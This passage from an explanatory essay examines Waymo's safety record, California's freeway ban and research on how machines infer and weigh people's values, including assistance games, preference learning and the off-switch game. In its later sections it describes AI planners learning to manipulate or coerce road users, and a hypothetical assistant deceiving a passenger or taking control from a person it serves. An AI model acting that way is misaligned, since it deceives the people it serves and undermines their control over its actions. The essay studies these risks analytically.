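Waymo's figures would also miss some harm from unexpected stops. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits an oncoming car, the comparison leaves out the crash because nothing touched the robotaxi. The figures for human drivers omit such crashes too, but the omission matters more for a car that tends to stop in unusual places.

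At intersections, the reduction is far greater than half. If Waymo's cars had avoided only the crashes they would have caused, other drivers would still have hit them about 200 times. There were actually 15 injury crashes, so the cars must also avoid most of the crashes that other people's mistakes would otherwise cause. They might do this by predicting what those people will do, reacting quickly, or approaching intersections more slowly.

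### California's freeway ban

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. The company stopped driving on them in May 2026 after several robotaxis entered sections closed for construction, and a federal recall followed in June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported in late July that freeway service was returning.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

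The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November and announced the decision six days later. It called the driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where, KQED reports, construction workers and equipment were present. Waymo replied that an incident on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

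A car that drives into a closed lane at freeway speed endangers workers, even if nobody happens to be in its path. Waymo's June recall report had already described more than a dozen such incursions, so the problem continued after at least one attempt to fix it. The low injury rate on ordinary streets doesn't show that the cars are safe around closed freeway lanes, where the speeds and hazards are different.

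The ban applies only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway service in all five areas where it had offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars still carry passengers on other streets. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timetable, and by early December neither the DMV nor Waymo had announced an end to the restriction.

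Better models of individual drivers would do little to keep the cars out of the construction zones. The cars need to recognise cones, signs and closed lanes, and to stay out even when the road beyond looks empty. The traffic break is closer to a social problem, because the officers were moving their vehicles in a way that told everyone to stay back. But as with school buses and emergency scenes, a car could respond correctly by recognising the situation and following a simple rule, such as never passing police vehicles that are holding back traffic.

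### What does a low injury rate prove?

Waymo's safety record compares its cars as a whole with human drivers. The cars already forecast what other people will do, but they also have sensors covering every direction, and they never drink or look at a phone. Any of these could explain much of the difference. The record therefore can't show how many injuries Waymo's forecasts prevent, or whether a more explicit model of intention would prevent more.

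In principle, a company could test whether an intention model prevents crashes by running two otherwise identical fleets, one with the model and one without. Suppose removing the model doubled injury crashes with pedestrians. If each fleet drove 271 million miles, we would expect about seven such crashes with the model and 14 without it. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, so even this enormous and ethically dubious experiment might fail to detect a doubling of the risk. Closed-loop simulations of real near misses are a more practical test, provided the simulated people react realistically.

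The safety record is evidence against the claim that a car needs a human-like theory of mind to have a low injury rate. The human drivers in the comparison have a theory of mind, yet they injured pedestrians at more than ten times the rate of Waymo's cars. Waymo's cars still make social mistakes that most human drivers would not, such as trying to pass a police traffic break, but their attention, caution and quick reactions seem to more than make up for whatever they fail to understand about people.

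The cars may still need to infer some intentions. Waymo's networks may have learned a good deal about people's goals without anyone labelling those goals, and the cars might be more dangerous without that information. The evidence also comes from surface streets in five American metropolitan areas without much snow, where remote staff can help when a car is unsure. A car that relies on caution and wide margins might have more difficulty in the old city centres that worried Wann, where pedestrians are closer and there is less room to stop.

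## What does driving show about agents that must infer what people want?

Waymo's cars rarely injure anyone, but people want more from a car than safety. Cyclists want it to leave them room, and passengers want to arrive on time. Researchers call an agent value-aware if it represents what people care about and uses that to decide what to do. According to *Awareness in robotics* (2024), such a system also uses those values to justify its decisions. Behaving well is not enough to meet this standard. A car isn't value-aware if it gives cyclists plenty of room only because its software happens to keep it close to the centre line.

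### Predicting, inferring and giving weight

Suryana and colleagues showed their experts a scenario in which an AV is stuck behind a slow cyclist. The passenger has an important meeting, the cyclist wants a safe distance, and the authority that painted the double yellow lines wants everyone to stay on their own side of the road.

A car can predict what a cyclist will do without inferring what the cyclist wants. If the cyclist is riding at 15 km/h, a constant-velocity forecast puts them about 21 metres further on after five seconds. This forecast is usually enough for the car to avoid hitting them.

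The car can also infer what the cyclist wants and give it no weight. Suppose the cyclist keeps looking back and moves towards the kerb whenever the car gets close. A planner with a good model of goals might infer that the cyclist is nervous and wants more room. If its rewards cover only collisions and journey time, the car may squeeze past because it predicts that the cyclist will move over under pressure, and the better model would then have made it treat the cyclist worse.

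To give weight to the cyclist's wishes, engineers have to include them in the planner's rewards, perhaps as a penalty for every second the car spends within 1.5 metres of the cyclist. Engineers already know that most cyclists dislike close passes, so they can do this without having the car infer anything about individuals. The car would then leave the same gap for a racing cyclist who didn't mind close passes.

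Inferring what the people in this scenario want takes little theory of mind. Deciding whose wishes should count for more is harder, and the experts disagreed about it. Only one expert, the only one with a legal background, said explicitly that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, partly because a car that follows closely for a long time can frighten a cyclist. Experts on both sides cited safety. They were AV specialists, mostly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, so a group of cyclists might have judged differently.

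### Assistance games

The assistance game is a well-known proposal for building machines that give weight to what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these probabilities based on what the person does. Stuart Russell, a co-author, has since proposed this as a general approach to AI, in which machines aim to satisfy people's preferences and learn those preferences from behaviour.

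Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a person's goals, but it doesn't specify what a robot should do with them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a robot adopted the goals it inferred, it would observe people in the morning and end up wanting coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is for the person to get the coffee.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot what they want. In one of the researchers' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot might then conclude that they strongly prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot can conclude that they like both about equally and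 make 50 of each, worth 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best joint strategy reduces to solving a POMDP, the same kind of problem that the self-driving golf carts solved. The carts' planner also estimated pedestrians' goals, but its reward did not increase when pedestrians achieved them. A planner can use the same beliefs about a person either to help them or just to get past them.

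Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In the game, an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. With a simulated player, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house on average and cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks. However, training it required a model of how people build, and an assistant trained with a poor model could do badly with real people.

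This approach suits a car and its passenger, who can correct the car and will probably ride in it again. It suits the cyclist much less well, because the car isn't there to assist the cyclist, who has only a few seconds to teach it anything and little reason to do so.

### One car and many strangers

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to a machine that acts for several people with different preferences, and mentions autonomous vehicles as a case where this matters. Such a machine can't satisfy everyone, so its designers must choose how to combine people's interests.

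Suppose an AV is at the head of a queue and a slow pedestrian wants to cross. Stopping puts a burden of 1 on each of the ten people in the queue, while driving on puts a burden of 6 on the pedestrian. If the car minimises the total burden, it drives on, because 6 is less than 10. If it protects whoever would lose most, it stops, because 1 is less than 6. The car may be able to estimate these burdens better by observing people, but it can't learn that way which method of combining them is right.

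People also gain a reason to mislead the car. If the car minimises the total cost, a pedestrian who can make it estimate their cost at 12 instead of 6 gets to cross. Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem from voting theory to show that this problem is hard to avoid when people care much less about the actions that reveal their preferences than about what the machine does afterwards. Any non-random method that gives each person a best strategy, whatever the others do, must then either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide.

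People have less reason to mislead a machine if they lose something by doing so. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* that people reveal their preferences honestly if they have to earn enough of the reward through their own actions. Traffic has traditionally worked a little like this. Someone who steps out in front of a human driver accepts a risk, which suggests that they badly want to cross. A car that always yields removes most of that risk, so stepping out in front of it reveals much less about how badly someone wants to cross.

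### Why behaviour doesn't reveal values

Behaviour can be a poor guide to values even when nobody is trying to mislead. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated drivers who chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network and gave different weights to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced their choices almost perfectly, but the test was easy because the simulated drivers always took the best route by their own weights, and the method used their complete decision rules instead of a sample of trips.

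Real people make mistakes. Suppose a passenger leaves home late every morning and asks the car to hurry. She may prefer ten more minutes at home to a calm journey, or she may want a calm journey but always underestimate how long it will take.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this ambiguity is general. It describes a person as a goal plus a way of turning goals into actions, which includes all the person's biases. For any goal and any behaviour, there is some way of turning that goal into that behaviour. The pedestrian waiting at our kerb may want to stay safe and be good at it. But the same behaviour fits someone who wants to be hit and always picks the worst action for achieving that, or someone who has no goals and waits out of habit. More observation won't help, because we can make all three explanations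 fit everything the pedestrian ever does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Reversing both the goal and the way of pursuing it makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity can't rule out the explanation that the pedestrian wants to be hit. The explanation with no goals is probably simpler than the sensible one, because it only has to describe what the pedestrian does, while the sensible one also has to specify when people make mistakes and how bad those mistakes are.

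Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture and support it with examples. Their argument also assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. But the basic ambiguity doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language. To resolve it, we have to assume something about what people want or how they make mistakes, such as that people generally don't want to be hit by cars. People make assumptions like this about each other all the time, and often agree on them.

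The problem matters much less to a car that only has to forecast a path. All three explanations predict that the pedestrian will wait, so the car can use any of them, or none. Both explanations of why the passenger is late also predict that she will ask the car to hurry tomorrow, but they imply different ways to help her. If she values the time at home, the car should take the fastest route, but if she misjudges how long the journey takes, it should suggest leaving earlier.

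Forecasting avoids the problem only where the car has good evidence of how people behave. Suppose the car starts sending the passenger an accurate journey time before she leaves. She will probably leave earlier if she had been misjudging the journey, but not if she values the extra ten minutes. Her response is therefore evidence about which explanation is right, but only if we assume that she makes sensible use of accurate information.

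### When does influence become manipulation?

A planner that models people's reactions can learn to push them into yielding even if nobody designed it to. Sadigh's planner did this when it blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that systems that can easily influence people will often have incentives to do so, because their rewards tend to depend on what people do. It proposes judging manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

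A car's incentives and intent don't distinguish manipulation from courtesy. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cites a definition under which a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. A car that brakes early so that a pedestrian will cross promptly meets this definition, and so does a car that lurches forward to scare the pedestrian back.

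Covertness is a more useful test for manipulation, but it misses open pressure. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* gives the example of guilt trips, which can be manipulative even when the target sees what is happening. Similarly, a driver who is being tailgated knows what the driver behind wants, and may move over anyway because staying put feels dangerous.

For traffic, it makes more sense to ask whether the car's movement accurately shows its plan, and whether the other person can safely refuse. A car that keeps a steady speed because it plans to go first, but will stop if a pedestrian steps out while it still has room to do so, is negotiating in the ordinary way. So is one that indicates, moves towards a gap and drops back if the next driver closes it. A car that accelerates towards a crossing where it already plans to stop is bluffing, which is manipulation. Tailgating accurately shows the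 car's aim but makes it unsafe for the driver ahead to refuse, so it is closer to coercion. Suryana's experts made a similar distinction. Some wanted AVs to encourage safe, predictable responses when merging, and one said that AVs must avoid actions that appear threatening.

Engineers can also make the planner pay for influencing people. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) gives the car a courtesy reward of e^(−*D*). Here *D* measures how far the other driver's predicted behaviour differs from what it would have been without the car:

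*D* = sum over the driver's possible actions of P(action without the car) × ln[P(action without the car) / P(action with the car)]

Suppose a driver would keep their speed 90 per cent of the time and brake 10 per cent if the AV weren't there. If the AV merges into a large gap, the driver keeps their speed 80 per cent of the time and brakes 20 per cent, so *D* is 0.04 and the courtesy reward is 0.96. If the AV cuts in, the driver keeps their speed 20 per cent of the time and brakes 80 per cent, so *D* is 1.15 and the reward is 0.32.

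This courtesy reward treats any change in another driver's behaviour as an imposition. An AV that slows early for a hidden queue helps the driver behind by making them slow down too, but it loses courtesy reward. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) instead counts the extra inconvenience the car causes, which would handle this case better but requires an estimate of what the driver minds. Someone must then decide how to weigh courtesy against the car's progress. According to the paper, this trade-off is difficult to set, and copying it from human drivers may be wrong.

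Pressuring people may also stop working over time. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), an autonomous car used existing methods to try to make people slow down or yield. It succeeded at first, but over repeated encounters people in the online study learned to ignore it, and the 12 who took part in person learned to anticipate and avoid it. At a roundabout people rarely yielded to it, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. Robotaxis will probably have the same problem, since local drivers meet cars running the same software every day. Honest signals should keep working for longer, because people benefit from responding to them.

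### Do cars bypass values or inherit them?

Waymo's safety record could be taken as evidence that machines can be safe without inferring people's values, since nothing the company has published describes a component that works out what each pedestrian cares about. If good forecasts, caution and constant attention are enough on the road, perhaps engineers can make other machines safe by restricting what they do. This would avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

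The opposing view is that the rules of the road already contain the values. A low speed limit outside a school reflects a judgement that children's safety matters more than drivers' time. The law on zebra crossings gives the slow pedestrian priority over the queue of ten. Legislators made these choices after long public argument, and a car that follows the rules applies their judgement without representing the reasons for it. Several of Suryana's experts treated traffic law as a moral baseline, partly because it gives a clear standard when the right action is uncertain.

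This view explains more of how the cars work. Even worst-case planning, which seems to involve only physics, depends on people's decisions about how much risk is acceptable and what a car may assume about others. Engineers must also decide how many needless stops to accept to avoid one collision. But people can make all these decisions in advance, so those who think values can be bypassed are right that the car may not need to infer values during a journey.

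Following written rules is not always enough when a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. One of Suryana's experts said that British law allows a driver to overtake there if the cyclist is riding below 10 mph, and a car in Britain could follow that exception like any other rule. Where the law has no exception, the car must either wait behind the cyclist or judge whether crossing into an empty lane would defeat the purpose of the line. To make that judgement, it would need some representation of what the rule is meant to protect.

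### How far does the lesson travel?

*Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* claims that autonomous cars will need to infer the mental states of drivers and pedestrians, and makes a similar claim about AI in healthcare, including dementia care. Cuzzolin likewise sees theory of mind as useful for AI safety in general. Waymo's record is some evidence against the claim about cars, at least for avoiding injuries. It is much weaker evidence about healthcare because, for several reasons, not knowing what people want matters unusually little in driving.

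Everyone on the road wants to avoid a collision. The United Nations benchmarks for AVs compare them with a competent and careful driver in situations such as a car cutting in. Suryana and colleagues note that these benchmarks are ethically straightforward because everybody benefits if the AV does well. Encounters on the road are also short. If a car misjudges what a pedestrian wants, the pedestrian usually loses a few seconds and never has to deal with that car again.

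By comparison, an AI system that manages money for someone with early dementia might do so for years, so small misjudgements would add up. The person may want to give generously to a grandchild while the rest of the family wants to save for care, and no rule like the one at a zebra crossing settles whose wishes take priority. The person's behaviour is also harder to interpret than a road user's. An unusually large gift could express a lifelong value or be a symptom of the illness, and the right response depends on which it is.

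The system would also have many chances to change what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change from one round to the next, but it assumes that the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, which rules out a system whose actions alter those preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related danger, that a machine trying to serve an irrational person's preferences may do best by taking control away from that person. The late passenger's car could get her to work calmly and on time by setting her clock ten minutes fast. This would give weight to what she wants, but it would also deceive her.

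A car that can't infer what someone wants can usually slow down. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a more general case, in which a robot that is uncertain what a person wants has an incentive to wait and let the person decide. It also finds that making the robot more uncertain than necessary makes its actions less valuable, much as an overcautious car delays everyone. Waiting works only if it does little harm and the person can make the decision. Someone with dementia may be unable to decide whether to pay the rent, for example, and it will go unpaid while the system waits.
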